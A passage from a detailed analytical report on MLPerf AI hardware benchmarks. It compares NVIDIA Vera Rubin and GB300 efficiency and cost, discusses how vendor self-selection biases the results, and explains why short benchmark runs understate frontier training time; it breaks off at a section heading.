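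| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 | 18.7 |
| Power (kW) | 100.89 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 | 0.9 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 36.8 | 11.1 |
| Tokens per second per accelerator | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Requests per accelerator | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Power per accelerator (kW) | 3.15 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The headline figure of "more than 10x" per kilowatt is arithmetically right, but the 28-fold gap per accelerator is suspiciously large because no part of the hardware improved that much. Vera Rubin's speed-ups over the GB300 in MLPerf Training were all below 2, and even its peak 4-bit arithmetic speed is only 5 times that of the older GB200.

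Most of the gap comes from batching, because the GB300 was handling one request per accelerator and Vera Rubin was handling 32. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports another Vera Rubin result, in which output rose from 804 tokens per second with five requests in progress to 48,929 with 1,536. That is a 61-fold increase on the same class of system, and performance per watt would stay level only if power draw also rose 61-fold.

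In NVIDIA's defence, the GB300 may be unable to handle more than this light load at that response speed. If users require 50 tokens per second and the older GB300 system can serve only 48 users at that speed, its poor efficiency is a real disadvantage for its owner. But it may not have been at its limit, because it was still giving each user 56.2 tokens per second. The step method that MLCommons uses does not count the users the GB300 could have added by slowing down.

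The batching formula given earlier for inference can be used to estimate roughly how much this could matter. Slowing from 56.2 to 50.4 tokens per second makes each step 11.5% longer, which leaves room for a larger batch. If half of the GB300's step was fixed time for reading parameters, the larger batch would raise its throughput by 10%, and the ratio per kilowatt would fall from 11.1 to 10.1. If 90% was fixed, throughput would rise 93% and the ratio would fall to 5.8. Both shares are hypothetical, but a light load suggests that the real share is high. The GB300's neighbouring runs could help narrow this down, because every point on the public chart links to a detailed report (MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*).

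The GB300 also did better on the second component of response speed, the wait for the first token. The slowest tenth of requests waited at least 4.7 seconds on Vera Rubin and at least 2.3 seconds on the GB300. The Vera Rubin run would therefore not meet a service's promise to deliver the first token within three seconds for 90% of requests.

The difference in system size is harder to assess. Dividing by kilowatts removes the direct effect of having more GPUs, but 48 GPUs may coordinate less efficiently than 32. The software may also differ. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and Nebius ran coding agents on a single eight-GPU B300 server. Keeping earlier context in shared flash storage, so the GPUs didn't have to reprocess it, raised output 3.7-fold on the same chips. A difference in caching between the two Kimi K3 entries could explain a good part of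 the gap.

NVIDIA's text refers to "provisioned power", which normally means the capacity set aside for a system, but its footnote says "operating power", which suggests the power the system draws. The GB300's round 60 kW looks more like an allowance than a measurement. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, lists a rating of 132 to 140 kW for a full GB300 rack of 72 GPUs, or 88 to 93 kW for 48 GPUs. With those figures the ratio would rise to between 16 and 17, so the error, if it is one, works against NVIDIA.

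The Vera Rubin result was also still provisional when NVIDIA published the comparison on 16 November. Nexithon Technologies describes a later result, which it dates to 23 November, but its article gives neither the model nor the power, so that result can't replace either number in the ratio.

Other measurements give similar results, though all of them come from companies that sell the system. CoreWeave reports that Vera Rubin produces 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. NVIDIA gives a range of 5 to 10 times for three models in Endpoints, including Kimi K3. The gain is much larger at faster response speeds, with NVIDIA claiming up to 30 times on DeepSeek V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. These results suggest that Vera Rubin is 5 to 10 times as efficient as the GB300 when serving large agent models at around 50 tokens per second. The multiple probably depends as much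 on where the older system reaches its limits as on the new chip.

Vera Rubin's 3.15 kW per accelerator in inference is 1.6 to 1.7 times the GB300 rack's rating per GPU. If power differs by the same factor in training, the median training speed-up of 1.5 would mean about 10% less work per watt, and even DeepSeek-V3's speed-up of 1.94 would mean a gain of only 13% to 20%. This estimate compares an inference figure with a rating, so it can't replace metered training runs, but it is reason enough not to apply the tenfold claim to training.

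### Adding a price

Some benchmarks do report cost. The TPC's database tests publish a price per unit of performance, and DAWNBench listed the cost of a training run on rented cloud machines alongside its duration. Among current benchmarks, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* converts measured throughput into dollars per million tokens, using hourly rates from the firm's own model of the cost of owning and running each system.

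MLPerf would struggle to publish an official price with each result. Preview and internal systems have no market price, and large customers negotiate theirs in private. Rental rates change from month to month, so a published price would go out of date while the time to train stayed valid. Rival submitters would also have a new figure to dispute in review.

Readers can add a price themselves. If a new accelerator is s times as fast and costs p times as much per hour, it does s times the work for p times the money, so

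change in performance per dollar = s ÷ p

A new chip is a better buy than the old one when speed rises by a larger factor than price. NVIDIA's cost claims for software updates are a special case in which the price stays the same. When the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 rose 2.7-fold on unchanged hardware, NVIDIA announced that the cost of each token had fallen by more than 60%, which matches the calculated drop of 63% (1 − 1 ÷ 2.7). In a footnote to a similar claim, NVIDIA acknowledges that token cost is not an official MLPerf metric.

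Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, gives median on-demand rental rates for August 2026 of $3.38 an hour for the H100, $6.22 for the B200 and $7.98 for the B300. The speed-ups below are from the LoRA chain, and some come from the rack versions of these chips, so the results are approximate.

| Step | Speed-up (s) | Price ratio (p) | Performance per dollar (s ÷ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
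| H100 to B200 | 2.51 | 1.84 | 1.36 |
| B200 to B300 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 0.99 |
| H100 to B300 | 3.19 | 2.36 | 1.35 |

A customer who moved from the H100 to the B300 in August 2026 would have got 3.2 times the speed but only 35% more training per dollar. The 35% figure reflects the market at that time and is a poor measure of progress, because owners of older chips have to cut their rates until someone will rent them. Those cuts pull s ÷ p towards 1 however much the hardware has improved. An analyst measuring progress would use each chip's price when it was new, adjusted for inflation.

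### What a rental price includes

An hourly rate normally covers the accelerator, its share of the server and network, electricity, cooling, space, staff, financing and the provider's profit. It also has to cover the hours when nobody rents the machine. Storage and data transfer often cost extra, and so does the customer's own engineering time.

Profit and idle time can affect performance per dollar more than anything MLPerf measures. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a rate of 6,083 tokens per second per GPU and a cost of $0.10 per million tokens at "hyperscaler pricing", meaning for the largest cloud companies. At 21.9 million tokens an hour, that is about $2.20 per GPU-hour, little more than a quarter of the median rental rate for the same chip in the same month. Rental rates also differ widely between providers. On 14 November 2026, Spheron, a cloud company, was charging $2.98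 an hour for an H100 and put CoreWeave's on-demand rate for Hopper at roughly $6.16. An analyst comparing two chips could create or erase a twofold gain by taking one chip's price from each provider. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* avoids this by averaging prices across many sellers, but it covers only the A100, H100 and B200.

SemiAnalysis' throughput figure is 132 times the GB300's 46 tokens per second per GPU in Endpoints, for the same model at a similar response speed. The workloads differ, and SemiAnalysis prices *total* tokens, including the long prompts that agents send, while Nexithon Technologies describes Endpoints rates as output tokens. A cost per token from one benchmark therefore can't be combined with throughput from the other.

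### What Vera Rubin would have to cost

No hourly price for Vera Rubin was public in mid-November 2026. Spheron reports that the largest cloud companies and CoreWeave hold the first allocations, and that smaller providers, including Spheron, are only taking pre-orders. The formula still gives a break-even price of s times the $7.98 rate for the B300.

Purchase prices give a second estimate of p, the ratio of Vera Rubin's price per GPU to GB300's. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports up to $8.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, and Wing VC gives $6 million to $6.5 million for a GB300 rack. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so p is between 1.35 and 1.47 at that top price.

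| Training test | Speed-up (s) | Break-even price per GPU-hour | Performance per dollar at these rack prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLRMv4, Qwen3.5 397B | 1.4 | $11.17 | 0.95–1.03 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA, FLUX.1 | 1.5 | $11.97 | 1.02–1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B | 1.6 | $12.77 | 1.09–1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.94 | $15.48 | 1.32–1.43 |

At the top reported price, a buyer gains no performance per dollar when training recommendation models and about a third or more when training a model like DeepSeek-V3. A lower rack price would improve performance per dollar in every row.

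Running costs change this only a little. Wing VC cites about $196 per kilowatt per month for data-centre space and 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for industrial electricity in the United States. Over an assumed four years at full power, a 140 kW GB300 rack would cost about $1.8 million to house and run. A Vera Rubin rack drawing 3.15 kW per GPU, or 227 kW, would cost about $2.9 million. Adding these costs to the purchase prices moves p to between 1.41 and 1.50. The purchase price is still at least three-quarters of the total for both racks, so an error in it matters far more than an error in the electricity bill.

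Sellers claim much larger savings for inference. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claims that Vera Rubin generates tokens for coding agents at one thirty-fifth of the GB300's cost, and Spheron quotes a CoreWeave estimate of about a tenth of Blackwell's cost. With p near 1.4, a tenfold saving requires a 14-fold speed-up per GPU. The Kimi K3 runs show a 28-fold speed-up, or about 14-fold if the GB300 could have reached twice the throughput. A tenfold saving is therefore plausible for a company that serves very large models to agents at 50 tokens per second. A company that buys the same rack to train models should expect to save 0% to 30%.

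## Allowing for vendors and systems that did not submit

The MLPerf results used so far include only those that companies chose to publish, so fast chips may be missing as well as slow ones. An estimate of progress in "AI hardware" based on these results may therefore describe only one or two suppliers.

### Who took part

MLCommons counts 24 organisations in Training v6.0, with 95 distinct systems and 13 types of accelerator. The accelerators all seem to have come from two companies, NVIDIA and AMD, the only chip makers in What The Chip Happened's charts. It counts 197 of the 227 closed-division results (87%) as running on NVIDIA chips, which leaves 30 for AMD. NVIDIA's chips appeared in all seven tests and AMD's in three.

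NVIDIA reports that 80% of closed-division submissions in v6.1 ran on its platforms. If both sources counted the same way, the share fell by about seven points in five months, and Google's TPU entries would explain part of the fall. Both figures are shares of submissions, not of the market, so a company that buys 100,000 chips and publishes no results doesn't affect them.

Inference rounds attract a similar number of organisations. There were 24 in v6.0 and 30 in v6.1, which also had five new chips, according to Digital Matters. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that 14 partners submitted results on NVIDIA's hardware in v6.0 and nine on AMD's.

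### Many submitters, few chips

Most submitters build servers or rent out computing time, and they buy their accelerators from other companies. They often share software too. In the statements MLCommons published with Training v6.0, KRAI says it based its Llama 2 70B LoRA entries on NVIDIA's code from v5.0, and CoreWeave says it trained Llama 3.1 405B with NVIDIA's NeMo framework.

Statisticians have a formula for how much independent information such results contain:

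effective number of results = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of results, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from what the submitters have in common, such as the chip and its software. If ρ is 0.9, ten results on one chip are worth 1.1 independent results, and so are 197. A result from another partner with the same chip therefore adds almost nothing to what we know about chips in general.

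AMD reports that its partners' training results came within 6% of its own on two language models, but that isn't independent evidence of how AMD's chip compares with a rival's. AMD lists ten partners, but the server maker MiTAC appears twice, once alone and once with Akash.

### The record by chip maker

AMD's submissions cover more of the suite than they used to, but still only part of it. AMD submitted its first multi-node training results in v6.0, running FLUX.1 on 64 GPUs. Oracle, working with AMD, ran the same test on 512 GPUs, which matched the scale of NVIDIA's largest FLUX.1 submission. AMD says it matched NVIDIA's largest training submission, but NVIDIA also trained DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GPUs in that round. No one submitted results on AMD chips for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-OSS 20B or the recommendation test. A shortage of large clusters could explain the gaps on DeepSeek-V3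 and Llama 3.1 405B, but not the gap on GPT-OSS 20B, which runs on a single eight-GPU server.

According to The Decoder, AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-VL in Inference v6.0 and entered Wan 2.2 only in the open division. Asked about DeepSeek-R1, an AMD representative told taekim that the company intended to submit results in the future (*Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*). AMD did so in the next round and took first place. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Mathews, 2026) lists five tests with results from AMD and its partners in that round, but Qwen3-VL is not among them.

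Google has entered its TPUs irregularly. It previewed its Trillium chip in Inference v4.1, as covered in insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024), and entered it again in v5.0 in April 2025. taekim reports that Google entered no TPU in v5.1 or v6.0, so MLPerf provided no new TPU inference results for at least a year. Google took part in Training v6.0, but its statement describes DeepSeek-V3 running on systems joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's technology for connecting GPUs. Its newer chip, Ironwood, appeared in Training v6.1 in November 2026, alongside more NVIDIA results.

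Intel submits inference results for the smaller end of the market. In Inference v6.0 it entered workstation GPUs and Xeon server CPUs. HardverFokusz reports that Intel made similar entries in v6.1, where its Xeon was the only CPU entered on its own. Intel is not on the list of submitters for Training v6.0. Its recent results are useful to someone who wants to run a model on a workstation, but they don't show how large data-centre accelerators perform.

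Amazon designs Trainium accelerators and Microsoft designs Maia accelerators for their own clouds. Neither chip had a result in Training v6.0. Amazon did not submit, and Microsoft's Azure submitted on NVIDIA GPUs. In v6.1, Azure's largest run used 10,240 NVIDIA GB200s, according to Koparkar.

Cerebras and Groq, which both market themselves on fast inference, were also missing from Training v6.0, and The Decoder notes that Cerebras was absent from Inference v6.0. Cerebras staff helped write the 2019 paper on the training tests, so unfamiliarity with MLPerf can't explain its absence.

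Chinese companies used to enter more often. The GPU designer Biren submitted inference results in September 2022 (MLCommons, *MLPerf Results Show Advances in Machine Learning Inference*, 2022). The next inference round, in April 2023, included Alibaba, the server makers Inspur and H3C, and the chip designer Moffett (MLCommons, 2023). None of these companies is on the list for Training v6.0, and neither is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's best-known alternative to NVIDIA's. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips partly according to their performance, which might make Chinese companies reluctant to publish speeds, but that is a guess. Whatever the reason, recent MLPerf training rounds cannot be used to estimate how far behind Chinese chips are.

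### How selection changes the figures

Suppose six companies each make one chip, and the chips' relative speeds on a test are 100, 90, 85, 60, 50 and 35. Each company publishes only if it expects to score at least 80.

| | All six chips | Chips that score at least 80 | The same, but the fastest company stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Average | 70 | 92 | 88 |
| Gap between fastest and slowest | 65 | 15 | 5 |

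If the fastest company submits but slower ones don't, the best published result is correct, but the average is far too high and the companies look much closer together than they are. If the fastest company doesn't submit, perhaps because it keeps its chips for itself, the best published result is too low.

Selection can also reverse a trend. Suppose the company at 60 improves its chip to 80 and starts publishing, and nothing else changes. The true average rises from 70 to 73, but the published average falls from 92 to 89. A falling average in MLPerf could therefore mean that more companies had become good enough to enter.

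Companies choose which tests to enter as well as which rounds. A chip might reach 95% of a rival's speed on two tests and 50% on the other five. If its maker enters only the first two, the chip's published results will average 95% of the rival's speed. The average across all seven tests would be 63%.

During MLPerf's review, a company can see its rivals' results before deciding whether to withdraw its own, which makes this kind of selection easy. *What The Chip Happened* assumes that NVIDIA's and AMD's partners also publish only flattering configurations.

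A vendor may submit a result even when it compares poorly with a competitor's. On FLUX.1 in Training v6.0, 64 of AMD's older MI325X GPUs took about twice as long as 64 NVIDIA B300s. AMD presumably published the result to show that its chips could train across many servers.

Some conclusions don't depend on which vendors submitted. A valid result shows that a system reached the target in a given time, so the best published result is a lower bound on attainable performance. An entry from Amazon or Huawei also would not change the ratio between two NVIDIA chips' times. The estimate that training speed per accelerator rose by 40% to 50% a year is therefore reasonable for NVIDIA's tuned systems.

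Missing entries can make progress across the industry look faster than it was, even though they can only make the best speed look lower. The rise in the best published speed is therefore not a lower bound on industry-wide progress. Suppose the best published speed is 80 one year, while an absent company's chip reaches 100, and both are at 120 a year later. The published best has risen by 50% and the true best by only 20%.

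These rounds provide no basis for claims about the average AI chip in use, or for ranking Trainium or Ascend against chips with results. Assuming that an absent chip would have done badly does not make such claims or rankings valid.

### Why companies stay out

Companies seldom explain publicly why they didn't submit results. When asked about DeepSeek-R1, AMD made a promise but gave no reason, and taekim reports no explanation from Google. Readers have to infer the companies' motives from their actions.

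Cost is the most obvious possible reason for not submitting, though computing time is a small part of it. The three runs behind the fastest Llama 3.1 405B result in v6.0 took about 965 GPU-hours each, which would cost roughly $18,000 in total at the August 2026 median rental rate for a B200. Months of engineers' time would cost far more, and a company with its own chip has to pay for most of that work itself. A start-up with its own software might have to rewrite every test, while NVIDIA's partners can start from NVIDIA's code.

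Cost may explain why a small company stays out, but it is unlikely to explain Google's choice. In Training v6.0, Google had the staff and the computers to enter DeepSeek-V3 on NVIDIA GPUs, yet it didn't enter any TPUs. Perhaps the TPU software for that model wasn't ready, or Google wanted to advertise its NVIDIA cloud service, or it expected TPUs to compare poorly.

Companies that don't sell their chips have less reason to submit. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, don't need to persuade server makers to buy Trainium or Maia, so they gain less from a good score than AMD does. MLPerf's availability categories would still let them enter.

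A vendor may not submit because it expects a poor result. This explanation should worry an analyst most, because it would mean that the missing systems tend to be the slower ones. AMD had no DeepSeek-R1 result in April 2026 and took first place in September, which fits this explanation. It fits equally well with AMD's engineers needing a few more months to finish the software. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because a chip with unfinished software would also have scored badly.

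Chip makers can also persuade customers without MLPerf. A company with a few very large customers can lend them machines to test their own models, which is more relevant to them than a standard test. Independent testers also publish comparisons, where readers can look for chips that are absent from MLPerf. SemiAnalysis, for example, measured Ironwood against Blackwell. Even NVIDIA, which has many MLPerf results, cites two independent benchmarks, AgentX from SemiAnalysis and AgentPerf from Artificial Analysis.

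### Record participation

MLCommons presents participation as one of MLPerf's strengths. Training v5.0 and v5.1 each had 20 participating organisations, and v6.0 had 24. MLCommons says that v6.0 set records for the diversity of systems, that 60% of the systems used more than one node, and that the number of cloud systems had more than doubled since v5.1. Inference v6.1 had a record 30 organisations.

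Claims of record participation need checking. Kanter called the 24 organisations in Inference v6.0 a record, but insideHPC reports 27 for the previous round, v5.1, and 25 took part in April 2023.

Fewer chip makers now participate. The April 2023 list includes at least seven companies that design chips: Intel, Moffett, NEUCHIPS, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Rebellions and SiMa. For Inference v6.0, taekim names only AMD, Intel and NVIDIA as makers of the accelerators tested. The four newcomers to Training v6.0 were Inventec, Netweb, TTA and Vultr, none of which designs AI accelerators. The number of inference results also fell, from more than 6,700 in April 2023 to 964 in v4.1, but this count is a weaker guide to participation because one organisation can submit many similar results.

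MLCommons is right that buyers choosing among servers or clouds have more results to compare, but those results come from the same few chips, so they add little to an estimate of how fast accelerators are improving.

### Checking a claim of leadership

Anyone who meets a claim that a chip "leads" or "swept" MLPerf can test it in four steps:

1. Count the rival chip makers with results on the same test, in the same division and, for inference, the same scenario. If there are none, the winner was the only chip maker in the race.
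2. Check which chip each rival used, and how many. What The Chip Happened notes that CoreWeave beat NVIDIA's own time on DeepSeek-V3 with 8,192 GPUs each, but CoreWeave had GB300s and NVIDIA had the older GB200s.
3. List the chips that a buyer might consider but that have no result.
4. Rewrite the claim so that it covers only the systems that took part.

In Training v6.0, NVIDIA's chips had the fastest time on all seven tests. AMD's chips appeared in only three, so NVIDIA had no competition in the other four. For instance, the DeepSeek-V3 results that Wccftech lists are all from NVIDIA systems. AMD and Oracle used older AMD chips on FLUX.1, so AMD's newest GPUs competed on only two tests, both small enough to run on one server. TPUs, Trainium and Maia had no results.

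NVIDIA has accumulated 291 MLPerf wins, which The Decoder says is nine times as many as all other submitters combined. That total also partly reflects who entered, because a company collects more wins by entering tests that its rivals skip. In Training v6.0, NVIDIA's chips had the fastest published time on all seven tests, but AMD's newest chips competed on only two of them.

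## Applying the results to frontier training and serving

Frontier AI companies train models that MLPerf has never tested, on clusters larger than any in its tables, for weeks or months. An MLPerf training result covers a few minutes of training on a published model that is usually at least eight months old. The result is still useful evidence about frontier training, because a long run repeats the same kind of step hundreds of thousands of times and MLPerf measures the speed of such steps well. The result is a much poorer guide to how long the whole run will take.

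### How old the models are

| Model | Released | First MLPerf round | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Training v3.0, June 2023 | 37 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Inference v5.0, April 2025 | 8 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Training v5.0, June 2025 | 10 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Training v6.0, June 2026 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Inference v5.1, September 2025 | 8 months |
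| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | Training v6.1, November 2026 | 9 months |

Business Wire's *MLPerf Results Show Rapid AI Performance Gains* (2023) announced the GPT-3 test, which had by far the longest lag. Tests also age while in the suite. GPT-3 stayed until v4.1 in November 2024, when the model was four and a half years old.

A lag in months can be converted into a gap in computing power. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train leading models grew 4 to 5 times a year up to May 2024. At that rate, a model that was at the frontier when it came out falls behind by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. For GPT-3's lag of 37 months, the total factor is roughly 70 to 140. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models agree fairly well with this range. By those estimates, GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 67 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.

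DeepSeek-V3 was never at the frontier in training computation. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens come to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If frontier training kept growing at the same pace until June 2026, the largest models by then used between 550 and 1,100 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3. Outsiders cannot check this because the leading companies no longer publish their training computation.

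### Why the tests arrive late

Every entrant has to be able to download the model and repeat the results, which rules out the closed models of the leading companies. OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters, so MLCommons had to train its own version. Kanter's conference slides, *MLPerf* (2023), report that building that test took more than 600,000 accelerator-hours and that many of the experiments needed on the order of 100 runs. The designers also had to find settings that worked in several software frameworks and number formats.

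Even when a model's weights are open, turning it into a benchmark can take months. According to MLCommons, the proposal to replace GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B dates from July 2024, the month Meta released the model, so the ten-month lag came almost entirely from developing the test. A task force compared candidates, Meta made the model available to all MLCommons members for benchmarking, and the designers abandoned their first starting point because its results varied too much. The inference test for the same model appeared two months sooner, perhaps because it didn't require studying how the model learns.

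The lag can leave the suite with the wrong kind of model. The task force chose Llama 3.1 405B partly because it considered the model similar in architecture and scale to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the developers of those models have published neither their architecture nor their scale. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, but in June 2026 Shriya Rishab, co-chair of the training working group, said in an MLCommons announcement that all the major new generative models of the previous two years had used sparse computation, often with a mixture of experts. If that is roughly right, the suite's largest test already had an outdated design when it was introduced, and it stayed outdated for a year.

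### What a pretraining test times

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. MLPerf's large pretraining tests start with a partly trained model and stop soon afterwards. According to Kanter, the GPT-3 test started from a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that had seen 12.5 billion tokens. Entrants trained it on about 1.3 billion more, or 0.4% of GPT-3's full training. This lowered the model's loss from about 2.78 to 2.69. Kanter said the test timed only a portion of training so that more organisations could take part.

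In its description of the Llama 3.1 405B test, MLCommons says that the GPT-3 test started from a checkpoint trained on 12.6 trillion tokens, which is almost certainly a slip for 12.6 billion. The checkpoint came from 4,000 updates, each using 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 12.6 billion. The English part of C4, the data set for the GPT-3 test, has only about 174 billion tokens, so training on 12.6 trillion would have meant going through it about 72 times. The wrong figure would lead readers to think the test covered a late stage of training rather than an early one.

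The Llama 3.1 405B test starts from Meta's finished model but replaces its tokenizer. Meta's model stores a row of numbers for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The new tokenizer has about 32,000 tokens, so the test loads only the first 32,000 rows. Row 500 still holds what the model learned about Meta's token 500, but the new tokenizer uses that number for a different piece of text. The model therefore has to relearn its vocabulary, while the layers above retain most of their earlier training.

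The run ends at a loss of 5.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.4% for the correct next token. The small Llama 3.1 8B test has a target of 3.3, or about 4%. Losses with different tokenizers aren't strictly comparable, but a model at 5.6 clearly predicts text badly. This has little effect on the speed of each step, because multiplying two numbers takes the same time whatever their values. But it means the number of steps in the test can't be used to estimate the number in real pretraining.

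In the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, the router tends to favour some experts heavily early in training, which leaves many GPUs waiting for the few that hold those experts. MLCommons found that this imbalance lasted for about half of the timed run. Starting from DeepSeek's finished model did not fix this, because the benchmark uses a Llama tokenizer and the router had learned to route tokens from DeepSeek's own tokenizer. The designers therefore trained the checkpoint for 50 more steps and made the result the official starting point. The experts are now balanced for more than 98% of the run.

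The test stops at a loss of 3.6, with a variation between runs of only 1.5%. Each update must use at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens, which is the largest batch DeepSeek used in its own training. The model ran just as efficiently with far smaller batches, but MLCommons wanted to prevent record attempts with batch sizes that no large developer would use. The learning rate follows from the batch size B:

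learning rate = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × √(B ÷ 16,384)

Entrants also may not limit how many tokens an expert accepts, a shortcut that would save memory.

These rules make the DeepSeek-V3 test a reasonable sample of the long middle stretch of training. The GPT-OSS 20B test also uses a mixture-of-experts model, but it starts from random parameters and stops at a loss of 3.34 (MLCommons, 2026). Its runs probably spend part of their time in the unbalanced state that the designers removed from the larger test. Starting from random parameters saves small organisations a multi-gigabyte download, but it makes GPT-OSS 20B a weaker guide to long training runs than DeepSeek-V3.

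MLCommons also appears to misstate the number of experts in DeepSeek-V3. It says the model has 160 routed experts per layer, spread uniformly across 64 GPUs, but 160 does not divide evenly by 64. DeepSeek-V3 has 256, or four per GPU. The wrong figure probably came from its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, which had 160. The error does not affect any result, because entrants run the actual model, but it would distort an estimate of how much traffic the experts create.

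### Two minutes against two months

CoreWeave titled its account of Training v6.0 "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes". The run used 8,192 GB300 GPUs for 2.02 minutes, or 276 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for the original pretraining, nearly 10,000 times as many. That is 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs.

DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made for export to China. The GB300 is 3.2 times as fast as the H100 on the LoRA chain, so CoreWeave's 276 GPU-hours are equivalent to roughly 880 on DeepSeek's chips, or one three-thousandth of the GPU-hours used for pretraining.

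Counting tokens gives a similar answer. NVIDIA reported a speed of 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU on this model. At six operations per active parameter for each token, that is about 7,400 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, the 1,024 GB300s that took 8.03 minutes in v6.1 processed about 3.7 billion tokens, or 0.025% of DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion. With the same batch size, that is about 60 updates of the model, compared with about 235,000 for DeepSeek's full token count. The true number of tokens processed is probably a little lower, since the calculation leaves out attention and the pauses for quality checks.

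### What a short run leaves out

Hardware breaks during long runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for instance to upgrade firmware. It traced about 78% of the 419 unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

That is one unexpected stop every three hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. At Meta's rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour, while CoreWeave's 276 GPU-hour run had about a 0.5% chance of an interruption. CoreWeave also looked for failing parts and checked firmware, clock speeds, temperatures and network links before the run. It says it used the same infrastructure as its customers, and there is no reason to doubt that, but a cluster is in its best condition in the first two minutes after an inspection.

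To limit the damage, developers save checkpoints during the run and restart from the latest one. Saving often wastes time, and saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If saving takes C minutes and failures come every M minutes on average, a standard approximation gives the best interval between checkpoints as

√(2 × C × M)

Suppose saving a checkpoint stops the run for one minute. On Meta's cluster, M was 186 minutes, so the best interval between saves is 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up about 10% of the time. With failures every 30 minutes, the best interval is 8 minutes and the share rises to about 26%. Large developers avoid losses this large by saving in the background and replacing broken machines quickly. Meta kept its cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time. MLPerf's training times don't reflect this engineering because the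 runs are too short to need it. The reference code for the GPT-3 test reserved 15 minutes at the end of a job to save one checkpoint, nearly four times as long as NVIDIA's fastest run of the whole test in 2023.

Settings also change during real training runs. DeepSeek raised its batch size in stages to the peak that MLPerf uses throughout. Meta also increased its batch size and adjusted its data mix during training. Smaller early batches give each GPU less work per step, so the average speed over a long run is likely to be lower than the speed at the peak batch size.

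The tests also use short contexts, with 4,096 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 8,192 for Llama 3.1 405B. Both developers later extended their models' contexts to about 128,000 tokens, which took DeepSeek another 119,000 GPU-hours. Meta's 16,384 GPUs achieved 41% of their peak arithmetic speed with 8,192-token contexts and 38% with 131,072-token contexts. Half as many GPUs achieved 43% with short contexts. Meta's engineers had to redesign how they divided the work to keep these losses small.

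Cluster size is the hardest omission to correct for. Salvator's *Acing the Test* reports that NVIDIA ran the GPT-3 test on 10,752 H100s in 2023, and the largest runs in Training v6.1 used 10,240 GPUs. MLPerf's largest runs have stayed about the same size for three years, while xAI, for example, opened a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 2024. Extending a scaling curve from 10,000 GPUs to 100,000 means guessing how a network that MLPerf has never measured would behave.

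### From step speed to a schedule

The speed of a step carries over to frontier training fairly well, provided the model, number format and context length are similar. So does the ratio between two chips. The time to finish needs a separate calculation, for which NVIDIA gives a formula:

days of training = total tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 86,400)

In NVIDIA's example, 128 H100s training a GPT-3 model process 88,862 tokens per second, so a trillion tokens would take 130 days. That estimate assumes that the cluster never stops. If it trains only 90% of the time, which is Meta's figure, the estimate rises to about 145 days.

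The same method gives an estimate of how long DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take on new hardware. If 2,048 GB300s each processed 7,400 tokens per second, the 14.8 trillion tokens would take 11 days. Dividing by 0.9 to allow for interruptions raises that to 12 or 13 days, and extending the context might add half a day. DeepSeek needed 54 days for the pretraining on the same number of H800s.

These results depend on the speed per GPU, which is very high with tuned MLPerf software. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* describes an open-source set-up that trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200s. Adding an 8-bit format and faster communication between experts raised the speed from 651 to 918 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, pretraining would take 91 days on 2,048 GPUs. The B200 is somewhat slower than the GB300, but by far less than a factor of eight. DeepSeek itself averaged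 about 1,540 tokens per second on each of its older H800s, which supports the view that a frontier developer's software is closer to the MLPerf entries than to the public tools of the day.

### The reinforcement-learning test

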